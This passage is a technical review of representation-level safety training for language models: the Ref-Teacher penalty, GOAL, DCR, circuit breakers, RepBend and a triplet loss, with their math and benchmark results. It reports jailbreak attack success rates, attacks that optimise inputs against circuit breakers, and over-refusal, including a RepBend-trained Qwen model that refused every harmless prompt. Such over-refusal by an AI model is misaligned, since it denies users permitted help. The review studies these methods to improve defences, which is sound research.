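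The step also lengthened the first activation, from 1 to 1.04. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) proves that this always happens, because a step perpendicular to a vector lengthens it. The paper studies image models that learn to give related images similar vectors. It also proves that the change in similarity per step shrinks with the square of the vectors' length, so training on cosine similarity tends to slow down as the vectors grow. The proof assumes that each step moves the vectors directly, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that all prompts share, so a language model's activations won't necessarily grow in the same way. Ham and colleagues report cosine similarities for their teacher but not lengths.

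### What is left for everything else

Only a share $1-c^2$ of an activation's squared length comes from the component orthogonal to $r$. That component has to encode everything else the model represents at that layer and token, including the topic of the request, its language and the format the user wants.

| Cosine similarity with $r$ | Squared length in all other directions | Strength of the push, compared with a right angle |
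|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.417 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.97 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

The two smallest similarities are the averages for harmless and harmful prompts at layer 18 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had no separation training. After separation training at λ = 0.1, 99.8% of harmful test prompts had similarities above 0.90 in the Qwen2-7B teacher and above 0.97 in the Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B teachers. For these prompts, the share outside $r$ therefore fell below 19% in Qwen and below 6% in the other two.

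Content outside $r$ isn't necessarily lost when its share of the vector is small, because a later layer could in principle amplify it. But Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before passing it to attention or an MLP. If that size is 10, the part of the vector outside $r$ has length 9.1 at a similarity of 0.417 and 2.4 at 0.97. Later layers then receive the same content at about a quarter of its former strength. The effect is the same whether training shrank that content or stretched the vector along $r$. Ham and colleagues attached LoRA adapters only to the query, key and value matrices of attention, so the MLPs kept the base model's weights, which were learned for content at its original strength. This is a plausible way for a strong penalty to damage the text a model writes, though nobody seems to have checked whether it happens in the Ref-Teacher.

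Stretching the vector enough to raise the similarity from 0.417 to 0.97, without shrinking any component, would make it nearly four times as long. Each later layer adds its update to the vector without rescaling it first, so an update of the usual size would also turn it much less than before.

For harmless prompts, the similarity to $r$ must also change sign. It is positive on average, because activations at a given layer have much in common and nothing centres the harmless group on zero. Reaching −1 means reversing the activation's component along $r$, and the activation becomes perpendicular to $r$ on the way, where the push is strongest. Losing content also matters more for harmless prompts, because a helpful reply depends on the details of the question, while a refusal can be much the same for every harmful request.

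The penalty constrains the activation at only one layer and one token, the last token of the request. Training could therefore make that activation little more than a label and leave the content at other tokens, where later layers can still use it. This protects the content only partly, because the same LoRA weights process every token, and a change that rotates the last token's activation may also rotate others.

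### How much damage a given weight allows

For the Qwen averages, the penalty on one harmless and one harmful prompt is $1.155 + 0.583 = 1.74$. It adds 0.17 to the loss at λ = 0.1 and 1.74 at λ = 1. If the cross-entropy is near 1, the penalty is a small part of the loss at λ = 0.1 and most of it at λ = 1.

These figures also put a rough ceiling on how much worse the teacher's text can get. Suppose training finds the lowest possible total loss. Making the replies worse to separate the activations lowers the total loss only if the cross-entropy rises by less than the weighted penalty falls. The penalty can't fall by more than 1.74, so the cross-entropy can't rise by more than 1.74λ. A cross-entropy of 1 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%. If the whole increase fell on harmless replies, that probability could drop to about 31% at λ = 0.1 and to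 about 6% at λ = 1. The model should still write sensibly at 31%, but it might not at 6%.

This calculation supports the warning in principle, but it gives only an upper limit on how much worse the teacher's writing can get. If the teacher can separate the prompts and still write well, its writing does not get worse at any weight. The limit also applies to the average over the training data, so a teacher might stay within it on Alpaca-style instructions and still do badly on prompts unlike any it has seen.

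The penalty's minimum is at +1 and −1 for every positive λ, so the weight doesn't set how far apart the activations should end up. With a smaller weight, the teacher falls short of that minimum only if cross-entropy opposes the separation or training ends too soon. Ham and colleagues trained the teacher for 20 passes over its data, about 20,000 updates, which gives even a weakly weighted penalty plenty of time to act. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so λ mainly determines the share of each update that goes toward separation. That share grows as the cross-entropy gradient shrinks, unless the teacher has already satisfied the penalty. A teacher trained at λ = 0.05 may therefore end up with much the same separation as one trained at λ = 1.

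### The sweep over λ

Ham and colleagues trained teachers with five penalty weights. They used each teacher to fine-tune a student on school mathematics problems, with 10% harmful data mixed in, and then scored the student.

| λ | Student's accuracy (%) | Student's harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 49.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 48.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 48.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 47.7 | 1.6 |

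Both measures are worst at λ = 1.0, consistent with the warning, but the differences are tiny. From the best row to the worst, the harmful score changes by 11 replies in 1,000 and accuracy by about 11 problems out of 872.

The differences look even smaller next to the paper's main results, which average three random seeds at the default settings, including λ = 0.1. The average harmful score there was 1.0 ± 0.5, and the average accuracy was 49.0 ± 0.5. The sweep's harmful score of 0.5 is better than that average, which equals the scores at λ = 0.3 and 0.5. At λ = 1.0, the harmful score is only slightly outside the seed variation. The 1.3-point drop in accuracy is more suggestive, but it comes from one run, and changing the filter's threshold moved accuracy by more than twice as much with no clear pattern.

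Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because these scores measure the student, while the warning is about the teacher. The teacher's faults can affect the student only through the filter and the example replies. The example replies get a tenth as much weight as the customer's data in the student's loss, and they answer prompts that the teacher already saw in training. A teacher that wrote nonsense in reply to unfamiliar questions could therefore still produce a good student.

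The sweep may also never have included a weakly separated teacher. The student's harmful score was 8.9 without the filter and 0.7 with it at λ = 0.05. By default, the filter discards prompts with a similarity above 0.9. If the group used that threshold throughout, the teacher trained at λ = 0.05 must have placed nearly all harmful prompts above 0.9, or they would have entered the student's training data. So the smallest weight in the sweep was probably enough to push harmful activations close to the end of the line. All five teachers would then be strongly separated, which would help explain why their students hardly differ.

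The student taught by Llama Guard 3 (harmful score 7.4, accuracy 49.5%) is a poor substitute for the missing λ = 0 row. Its accuracy is higher than that of the students in the sweep, but the difference is too small to show that separation lowers accuracy. Llama Guard 3 also differs from the Ref-Teacher in many ways besides the penalty.

The experiment suggests that developers using this method don't need to tune λ carefully between 0.05 and 1. It provides almost no evidence about whether the method distorts the model's internal representations.

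### Measurements that would test the warning

A better experiment would test the teachers directly. It would train them at weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with several seeds each, and have every teacher answer harmless questions unlike its training data. Graders could judge whether the replies make sense. Researchers could also measure KL divergence from the teacher trained at λ = 0, which would reveal smaller changes in the output, including at the first word of a reply.

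Incoherent replies alone wouldn't show that the constrained activation caused the problem. To find out how much content that activation had lost, researchers could train a linear probe to read the topic of a harmless request from it. They could also replace it with the corresponding activation from the λ = 0 teacher while the separated teacher is answering. If the reply became coherent again, the damage would be at that layer and token. If it didn't, the penalty might have caused damage through the shared LoRA weights, or the two teachers might have become too different for the swap to work.

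Anyone who then trained students would need to choose a new filter threshold for each teacher. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, the best threshold on Alpaca was 0.06. With a λ = 0 teacher, a filter fixed at 0.9 would probably let through almost every harmful prompt, making the penalty look far more useful than it is.

### Evidence from other separation losses

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without a separation loss for another method, GOAL, which the researchers designed to reduce over-refusal. The loss separates harmful prompts from harmless ones that look dangerous, using the last token's activation at the final layer. GOAL also edits the weight updates from those harmless prompts, removing the components they share with the main updates from harmful prompts. Both versions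 include this editing, so the comparison is in effect between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. The compliance column below averages results on five sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and the ability column averages four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

| Model | λ | Compliance with harmless prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 0 | 82.8 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
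| Gemma-7B-it | 0.1 | 85.7 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 87.4 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0 | 86.8 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.1 | 89.7 | 53.6 | 54.0 |

Adding the separation loss made all three models answer about three percentage points more of the harmless prompts, and general ability stayed almost the same. Adding it to plain fine-tuning, without the edited updates, lowered average ability by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Separation at this weight therefore does little harm to general ability, at least on multiple-choice tests.

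A weight of λ = 0.1 has different effects in the two methods. GOAL's loss is designed to produce similarities above 0.75 within a group and below 0.25 between groups, and it multiplies the differences by 80. If harmful and harmless activations overlapped, with similarities of 0.9 everywhere, the loss would be about 64 at the published settings. The Ref-Teacher's penalty can't exceed 4. GOAL's loss would therefore separate the groups far more strongly at the start of training, but its effect would weaken once they were moderately far apart, whereas the Ref-Teacher's penalty keeps pushing them towards opposite directions. The final separation depends at least as much on the loss's target as on λ.

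Chen and colleagues also varied λ together with the number of directions removed from the updates. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance on one set of harmless prompts and safety on a set of harmful ones stayed stable over a broad range, and results were consistently strong around λ = 0.1. They still warn that separation on its own might need a large weight to overcome the pull towards refusal, and that such a weight could harm usefulness or safety. Like the Ref-Teacher's designers, they argue this plausibly but don't demonstrate the harm.

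Chen and colleagues found that another separation method, DCR, reduced models' abilities. DCR, introduced in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), trains the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless but alarming ones in a separate stage before safety training. The length of that stage therefore partly controls how strongly the model is trained to separate them, as λ does in other methods. DCR lowered MLLU scores from 46.8 to 44.1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 53.7 to 51.4 on the 13B model. Scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell by about four points on each. Plain fine-tuning left both models' scores on these tests almost unchanged. However, Chen and colleagues developed a rival method, and DCR also differs from GOAL in the layer it targets, so the separate stage may not be the cause of the losses.

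DCR targets a middle layer partly to avoid this kind of damage, on the reasoning that a target deep in the network would lead training to change many parameters, which could hurt general ability. GOAL puts its target at the last layer and still preserved ability better, perhaps because it allows only a block of middle layers to change (layers 12 to 22 in Llama-2-7B-Chat). Which weights can change may matter as much as the layer where the loss applies.

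Steering experiments, which add a refusal direction to a model's activations while it runs, come closer to showing the effect of pushing too hard. Joad and colleagues found that stronger directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and that the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths and then closed. A developer who measured only refusals of harmful prompts would have kept increasing the strength past the point where the gap was widest. However, steering pushes every prompt towards refusal, while the Ref-Teacher's penalty pushes harmless prompts away from it, so a large λ needn't cause over-refusal in the same way.

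Adding a retain term can also limit the penalty's side effects. In *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation*, Zhao, Wang and Shen (2026) increase the distance between harmful and harmless activations, and use KL divergence to keep the model's outputs on harmless inputs close to those of the original model. They report large safety gains with comparable general ability. With such a term in the loss, the effect of the separation weight also depends on the weight of the retain term.

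*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) shows how the two weights interact in RepBend, a method that moves a model's activations on harmful text away from their original values. On Llama 3 8B, a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 on this movement gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. Removing the KL retain term made the model refuse more harmless requests, while setting the retain weight too high made it comply with more harmful ones. RepBend's developers searched five values for each of three loss weights and still found the method sometimes sensitive to the choice. They also acknowledge that it can produce gibberish.

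## Circuit breakers and RepBend: pushing harmful activations away from where they were

Circuit breakers and RepBend train chat models to resist jailbreaks. They compare each activation with the one the original model produced for the same text, whereas the Ref-Teacher's penalty compares every activation with one shared direction. If the text is harmful, they push the activation away from its old position, and if it is harmless, they hold the activation in place. Neither loss compares harmful activations with harmless ones, so the two groups move apart only as a by-product. Unlike the Ref-Teacher, the model these methods train is the one people will use, so any distortion affects them directly.

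### The circuit-breaker loss

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves a model's ability to produce harmful text intact, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still elicit that text. Their method targets the activations that occur while the model produces harmful text. They reason that these activations don't depend on which attack led to them, so the defence doesn't have to anticipate each attack.

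Training uses a frozen copy of the original model, with activations $h$, and a copy with LoRA adapters, with activations $h'$. Both copies read the same text. At step $t$ of $T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{harmful}}, h'_{\text{harmful}})\big) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{harmless}} - h'_{\text{harmless}}\big\rVert.$$

The first term falls as the new activation on harmful text turns away from the old one. It reaches zero when the two are at right angles and stays there if they turn further apart. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that this amounts to a margin. If the distance between two activations is $d = 1 - \cos$, then $\max(0, \cos)$ equals $\max(0, 1 - d)$, a penalty that is zero once the distance reaches 1.

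Simko and colleagues write the second term, the retain term, with a squared distance, but the algorithm Zou and colleagues published uses the plain distance. The difference matters mainly for small drifts, because a squared distance hardly penalises them, while a plain distance pulls on them as hard as on large ones.

With $\alpha = 10$, the value for Llama 3 8B, the weight on harmful text falls from 10 to 5 during training while the weight on harmless text rises from 0 to 5. Early training therefore concentrates on moving the harmful activations. Unlike the Ref-Teacher's penalty, the term for harmful text drops to zero once these activations are at right angles to their original directions, so the retain term can then correct drift on harmless text with little interference.

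The push also varies in strength. At the first step the two copies are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1 and its gradient is zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors presumably start the training. The push then grows as the activation turns, and is strongest just before the activation reaches a right angle, where the push stops.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss term for harmful text at layers 10 and 20, to every token of the request and the reply. They put LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. The harmful text came from an uncensored model. The harmless text included ordinary conversations from UltraChat and prompts from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

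Training Llama 3 required two adjustments because the model already refuses many harmful requests. A request followed by a harmful reply may not produce the activations of a successful jailbreak, so the team added examples containing only the harmful reply, without the request. This cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team also added refusals to the retain set. Without them, the attack success rate was lower, at 0.6%, but the model's general abilities suffered.

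### Why a triggered model writes nonsense

The harmful term specifies which direction an activation must move away from, but not which direction it should take instead. In a space of several thousand dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, and very few correspond to activations from the model's original training. The layers above layer 20 keep their original weights. They receive a vector unlike any they were trained on and turn it into next-token probabilities that make little sense.

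Zou and colleagues observed this when they started Llama 3's reply with the opening words of instructions for making a drug and compared activations with and without circuit breakers. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was still reading those words. Activations also often became much longer, although the loss doesn't reward length. When the team disguised the drug's name in a test on Mistral 7B, the change came later, after the model had begun to write. They report that models under attack commonly start on a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

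Nonsense is an acceptable response to a harmful request, and the paper lists "incoherent or refusal representations" as the intended targets. But a harmless question that resembles the harmful training data might also produce gibberish, which is worse than a refusal because it gives the user no explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest steering the activations towards something more meaningful, such as a refusal direction or the token that ends a reply, but they leave this for later work.

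### What circuit breakers cost

Zou and colleagues tested the trained models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using both the unmodified requests and nine kinds of attack. They also measured how often the models refused 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Average attack success (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average of six ability tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | WildChat refusals (%) |
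|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 7.60 | 65.4 | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| With circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 | 65.4 | 44.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1 | 8.05 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| With circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 6.2 |

MT-Bench has a language model grade replies to open-ended questions, so the stable scores suggest that the models still wrote coherently. The clearest drawback is in refusals, which rose on Llama 3 from about 11 of the 500 requests to about 31. For the models with circuit breakers, the refusal count also included gibberish, which the team identified by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

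The choice of loss affected this balance. An earlier method, RMU, uses a loss that pulls harmful activations towards a fixed random vector. On Mistral, this loss gave a lower attack success rate than the circuit breaker loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). On Llama 3, training with the RMU loss did not converge.

Moving harmful activations added fairly little protection beyond that of a detector that leaves the model unchanged. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify the activations of each token in a reply and stop the reply if any token looked harmful. Across five attack settings on Llama 3, the detector cut attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Both had the same refusal rate on WildChat. The attackers did not know about the detector, so the test overstates its protection.

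Later attacks were more successful against circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) challenged the original robustness claims in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Simko and colleagues then attacked the public Llama 3 model by optimising its input vectors directly, keeping the most harmful result from six attack configurations. The HarmBench classifier classified 90% of these attacks as successful, while StrongREJECT, a stricter classifier, classified 29% as successful. The rates differ largely because the HarmBench classifier tends to label a reply harmful if it begins by complying, even when the rest is nonsense.

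### RepBend: a distance with no limit

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* replaces the angle with Euclidean distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h'_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{safe}}\rVert - \alpha\lVert h'_{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{harmful}}\rVert - \beta\,C + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term is again a retain term. Its safe text includes harmless conversations, as well as harmful requests followed by refusals. The second term rewards the model for moving its activations away from their original values on harmful requests with harmful replies. The KL term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on safe text close to the original model's.

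$C$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of new activations on harmful requests, so subtracting it rewards the model for clustering them. Some of these requests come with harmful replies and others with refusals. Since the retain term keeps the refusal activations near their original positions, the clustering term probably pulls the activations for harmful replies towards those for refusals. This would give the harmful activations a target to move towards, which circuit breakers don't provide. On Llama 3, removing the clustering term made the model much less safe, while a broad range of positive values for $\beta$ worked about equally well.

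The distance term has no lower bound. Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful text is (3, 4) and the weight is $\alpha = 0.5$, the value published for RepBend.

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Circuit-breaker penalty | Distance from (3, 4) | RepBend distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −2.2 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | −3.5 |
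| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 50.2 | −25.1 |
| (30, 40) | 1 | 1 | 45.0 | −22.5 |

For an original activation of (3, 4), the circuit-breaker penalty is zero at (4, −3), while RepBend's loss keeps falling as the activation moves out to (40, −30) and beyond. RepBend's loss also falls if the activation is simply stretched tenfold, to (30, 40). Since later layers rescale each vector before using it, stretching alone would do little to stop them from using the harmful content.

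The push doesn't weaken with distance either. The gradient of $\lVert v\rVert$ has length 1 however large $v$ is, so an activation that has moved 1,000 units is pushed as hard as one that has moved 10. The retain term also pulls with constant strength, and at the published settings its coefficient equals $\alpha$. Suppose a weight update moves harmful activations by 100 units and harmless ones by 99. If the training code averages both distances in the same way, the sum of the first two terms falls by 0.5, which favours the update even though it moves harmless activations almost as far as harmful ones. Only the KL term could then discourage the update. With a squared retain term, or a limit on the harmful distance, such updates would soon increase the sum of the first two terms instead.

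RepBend relies on stopping training early instead of setting a limit. Its developers trained Mistral 7B for 300 steps and Llama 3 8B for 450, after searching over runs of 150 to 600 steps. They used Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. At their learning rate of 0.00001, an adapter weight could therefore move by at most about 0.003 on Mistral and 0.0045 on Llama 3. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps serves as a margin, but it limits how far the weights move, and the distance between activations differs from model to model. When the developers extended the method to two more models, they tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps, keeping the loss weights and target layers fixed.

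The harmful term covers every layer from 20 to the last. In an ablation on Mistral, the developers found that targeting late layers gave the lowest attack success, but noted that preserving general ability there takes more tuning. A plausible reason is that the last layer's activation feeds directly into the next-token probabilities, so no later layer can compensate for a large change.

### The results RepBend's developers reported

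RepBend cut the average attack success rate across eight tests from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3. The public circuit-breaker models had average rates of 11.7% and 8.0% on the same tests.

The reported side effects were small. Average ability over eight benchmarks fell by 1.5 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama 3. Llama 3's scores fell more in coding (56.3 to 52.4) and on a set of hard reasoning tasks (62.3 to 58.8), while its GSM8K score fell only from 74.5 to 73.0. Compliance with XSTest prompts fell from 85.1% to 84.1%.

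The two additional models responded differently. Qwen2.5 14B's compliance with XSTest prompts fell only from 86.7% to 82.2%, and its MT-Bench score rose. Gemma 2 2B lost more, with its compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which imitate the form of jailbreaks, dropping from 98.8% to 82.8%.

With RepBend, the model also produced broken text, repeating the fragment "illet" over and over in response to some harmful requests. On Llama 3, the developers found garbled replies to only 3 of HarmBench's 320 requests. They thought Mistral was more prone to them because its safety training was weaker, so its activations had to be bent more. They did not report how often harmless requests led to gibberish.

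### Two later evaluations

Simko and colleagues downloaded the models that the developers of both methods had released and ran standard ability tests on them. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Test | Form of answer | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 63.7 | 63.6 | 60.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Multiple choice | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
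| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | Multiple choice | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 51.7 | 51.6 | 60.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Written | 46.4 | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Written | 75.4 | 75.4 | 49.1 |

After RepBend training, the model's TruthfulQA score rose by 8 points when it chose between given answers but fell by 44 points when it had to write its own. Simko and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reject harmful replies also learned to reject false ones, which would explain the rise. The model could still tell good answers from bad ones, even though it had become much worse at writing them.

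In its written answer to a GSM8K problem about a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs, the RepBend model set up the sum correctly, then broke off into a string of fragments in which "illet" kept recurring. RepBend's developers had seen the same fragments in replies to harmful requests, so the mechanism meant for harmful text was apparently triggered partway through a school mathematics problem. Another failed problem was about hunting and used the word "killed", which might have helped to trigger the mechanism, but nothing in the problem about ants and bugs sounds dangerous.

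These results conflict with the 73.0% on GSM8K that RepBend's developers reported for Llama 3. The two teams' scores for the unmodified model are within a point of each other, so a harder test doesn't explain the difference. The released model may not be the one the developers evaluated. The prompts may also have differed. The sample answers in Simko and colleagues' paper copy GSM8K's notation, which suggests that their prompts contained worked examples. RepBend's training conversations may have included little text of that kind.

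The public RepBend model for Mistral 7B showed almost none of this damage. It scored 42.2% on GSM8K, compared with 41.8% for the original, and its score on written TruthfulQA answers fell by only 4 points. RepBend's loss therefore doesn't always ruin a model's writing. If the released models follow the published settings, Llama 3 trained for 50% more steps than Mistral. Because the loss's distance term has no limit, those extra steps could have pushed Llama 3's activations far enough to cause the damage. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether they did.

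Chua and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither original paper reports results for these models, so the group probably trained its own versions. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures refusals of harmless requests here. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and IFEval tests whether its replies follow explicit instructions. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

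| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, circuit breakers | Llama, RepBend | Qwen, original | Qwen, circuit breakers | Qwen, RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 43.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 63.2 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| XSTest refusals | 10.9 | 11.3 | 87.8 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 100 |
| CoCoNot refusals | 7.4 | 5.4 | 80.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
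| HumanEval | 62.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| IFEval | 52.1 | 49.2 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 0.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.55 | 7.74 | 5.16 | 8.24 | 7.91 | 1.00 |

The Qwen model trained with RepBend is useless as an assistant. It refused every harmless prompt in both sets, followed almost no instructions, and scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score. Its attack success rate of 1.9% is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model that refuses all requests also refuses harmful ones.

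RepBend can probably do better than this on Qwen. Its developers got good results on the larger Qwen2.5 14B after tuning the learning rate and number of steps, and Chua and colleagues may have used settings that overshoot on a 7B model. Both evaluations also come from teams presenting a rival method (a triplet loss for Simko and colleagues, HARC for Chua and colleagues), which gives them less reason to tune RepBend carefully. That objection is weaker for Simko and colleagues, who tested the models that RepBend's developers chose to release. The RepBend paper appeared before both evaluations, so it contains no response to them.

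Circuit breakers did little damage in both evaluations, but on Qwen they also had little effect. Attack success fell only from 63.2% to 50.9%, and one of the four attacks worked slightly better than before. A method that barely changes a model's behaviour will naturally preserve its abilities. The Llama results are more impressive because circuit breakers cut attack success by almost three-quarters, while refusals of harmless prompts and the MT-Bench score hardly changed.

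### Would a margin have prevented the damage?

Simko and colleagues proved that RepBend's loss without the KL term is a special case of their triplet loss with an arbitrarily large margin. They also trained a version of RepBend with a finite margin, which stops pushing harmful activations once they have moved far enough. On Llama 3, this version scored 73.8% on GSM8K and 45.3% on written TruthfulQA answers, both within two points of the original model's scores. It resisted most of their attacks at least as well as the public RepBend model did.

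The team's training runs lasted 1,100 steps, more than twice as long as RepBend's run on Llama 3. If the lack of a limit damaged the public model, a run that long without a margin should have done far more damage, so the result is good evidence that the margin helped. But the bounded version also measured distance partly by angle, and the team's published KL weight is 0.9, three times RepBend's. The heavier KL term alone might have protected the model's writing. Isolating the margin's effect would require training two models with settings that are identical except for the margin, and testing both at several points during training.

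A bounded loss doesn't strictly limit how far an activation moves. The circuit-breaker penalty doesn't depend on an activation's length, yet Zou and colleagues saw activations grow much longer. But once the loss reaches its bound, moving further no longer lowers it, so the retain term can pull the shared weights back towards their original behaviour on harmless text.

### Which tests notice the damage

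The collapse barely showed in MMLU scores. RepBend changed the score by 0.1 points on Qwen, which refused every XSTest prompt, and by 3.5 points on Llama 3, which gave almost no written answers on TruthfulQA. Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers. A model that would otherwise apologise or write "illet" still gets the point if it ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. The model also doesn't write a long reply, in which one odd token could lead to another.

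Like multiple-choice tests, written tests can miss the damage. Qwen's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, which both require the model to write, stayed within about a point of the originals. The prompt format may explain this. Evaluation programs often present math and coding problems as text to continue, without the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse fewer harmful requests without the template, so a model that refuses everything in a chat might still complete a program. Chua and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Llama 3's GSM8K answers failed because they broke down partway through, not because the model refused.

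The damage showed up on both IFEval and MT-Bench in every RepBend model that Chua and colleagues tested, probably because both benchmarks use ordinary requests and score the whole reply. But RepBend's developers had measured only a small drop on MT-Bench for Llama 3, from 7.84 to 7.71. If they tested the same model that they released, even a test that grades conversations can miss a fault that appears on other kinds of prompt.

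Tests of over-refusal can also miss the problem if their prompts end up in the training data. Zou and colleagues trained their models on XSTest prompts as part of the retain set. When RepBend's developers tested the public circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, it complied with 85.8% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than the original model. But it complied with only 52.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 92.0% for the original. The developers also trained their own circuit-breaker model on different data, and it complied with 89.2% of the same WildJailbreak prompts, so the circuit-breaker loss alone doesn't explain the drop.

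## The triplet loss: separation by relative distance

Unlike circuit breakers and RepBend, Simko and colleagues' 2025 method directly compares harmful activations with harmless ones. It trains a chat model with a triplet loss, which depends on how much closer an activation is to one reference point than to another. Once the difference is large enough, the loss no longer changes the activation.

### Contrastive learning and the margin

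Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar inputs nearby vectors and dissimilar inputs distant ones. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin introduced the triplet loss for recognising faces, in *FaceNet* (2015). Each triplet consists of an anchor $a$ (a photo of someone), a positive $p$ (another photo of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a photo of someone else). With a distance $d$ and a margin $m$, the loss is

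$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

It reaches zero once the negative is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive is. With a margin of 4:

| Anchor to positive | Anchor to negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 |
| 103 | 107 | 0 |

If the positive is 3 from the anchor and the negative is 7 away, the triplet just meets the margin of 4. The loss is already zero, so moving the negative out to 70 doesn't reduce it further. The loss is also zero at distances of 103 and 107, although the positive is now far from the anchor, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. Distances this large are impossible in the face-recognition network, where every vector has length 1 and no two can be more than 2 apart, but language-model activations have no such restriction.

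### Two triplets and a shared reference point

As in the circuit-breaker loss, $h$ is an activation in the frozen original model and $h'$ is the new model's activation on the same text. Let $\bar{h}'_{\text{harmful}}$ be the mean of the new activations over the harmful texts in the current batch. The loss for a harmless text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_{\text{harmless}}, h_{\text{harmless}}) - d(h'_{\text{harmless}}, \bar{h}'_{\text{harmful}}) + m_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

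and the loss for a harmful text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_{\text{harmful}}, \bar{h}'_{\text{harmful}}) - d(h'_{\text{harmful}}, h_{\text{harmful}}) + m_{\text{harmful}}\big).$$

A harmless activation should therefore stay closer to its old position than to the harmful mean, and a harmful activation should end up closer to the harmful mean than to its old position. The easiest way to achieve the second aim is to move all harmful activations to the same distant place, since that leaves them close to their mean. But the loss doesn't specify where that place should be or what the model should write when its activations are there. Simko and colleagues leave other choices of reference point to future work.

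The total loss adds a KL retain term on harmless text:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + 0.9\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The distance $d$ is an even mix of Euclidean distance and cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The margins are 500 for harmless text and 1,500 for harmful text.

Simko and colleagues chose this loss to give the activations four properties, which earlier losses enforce only in part:

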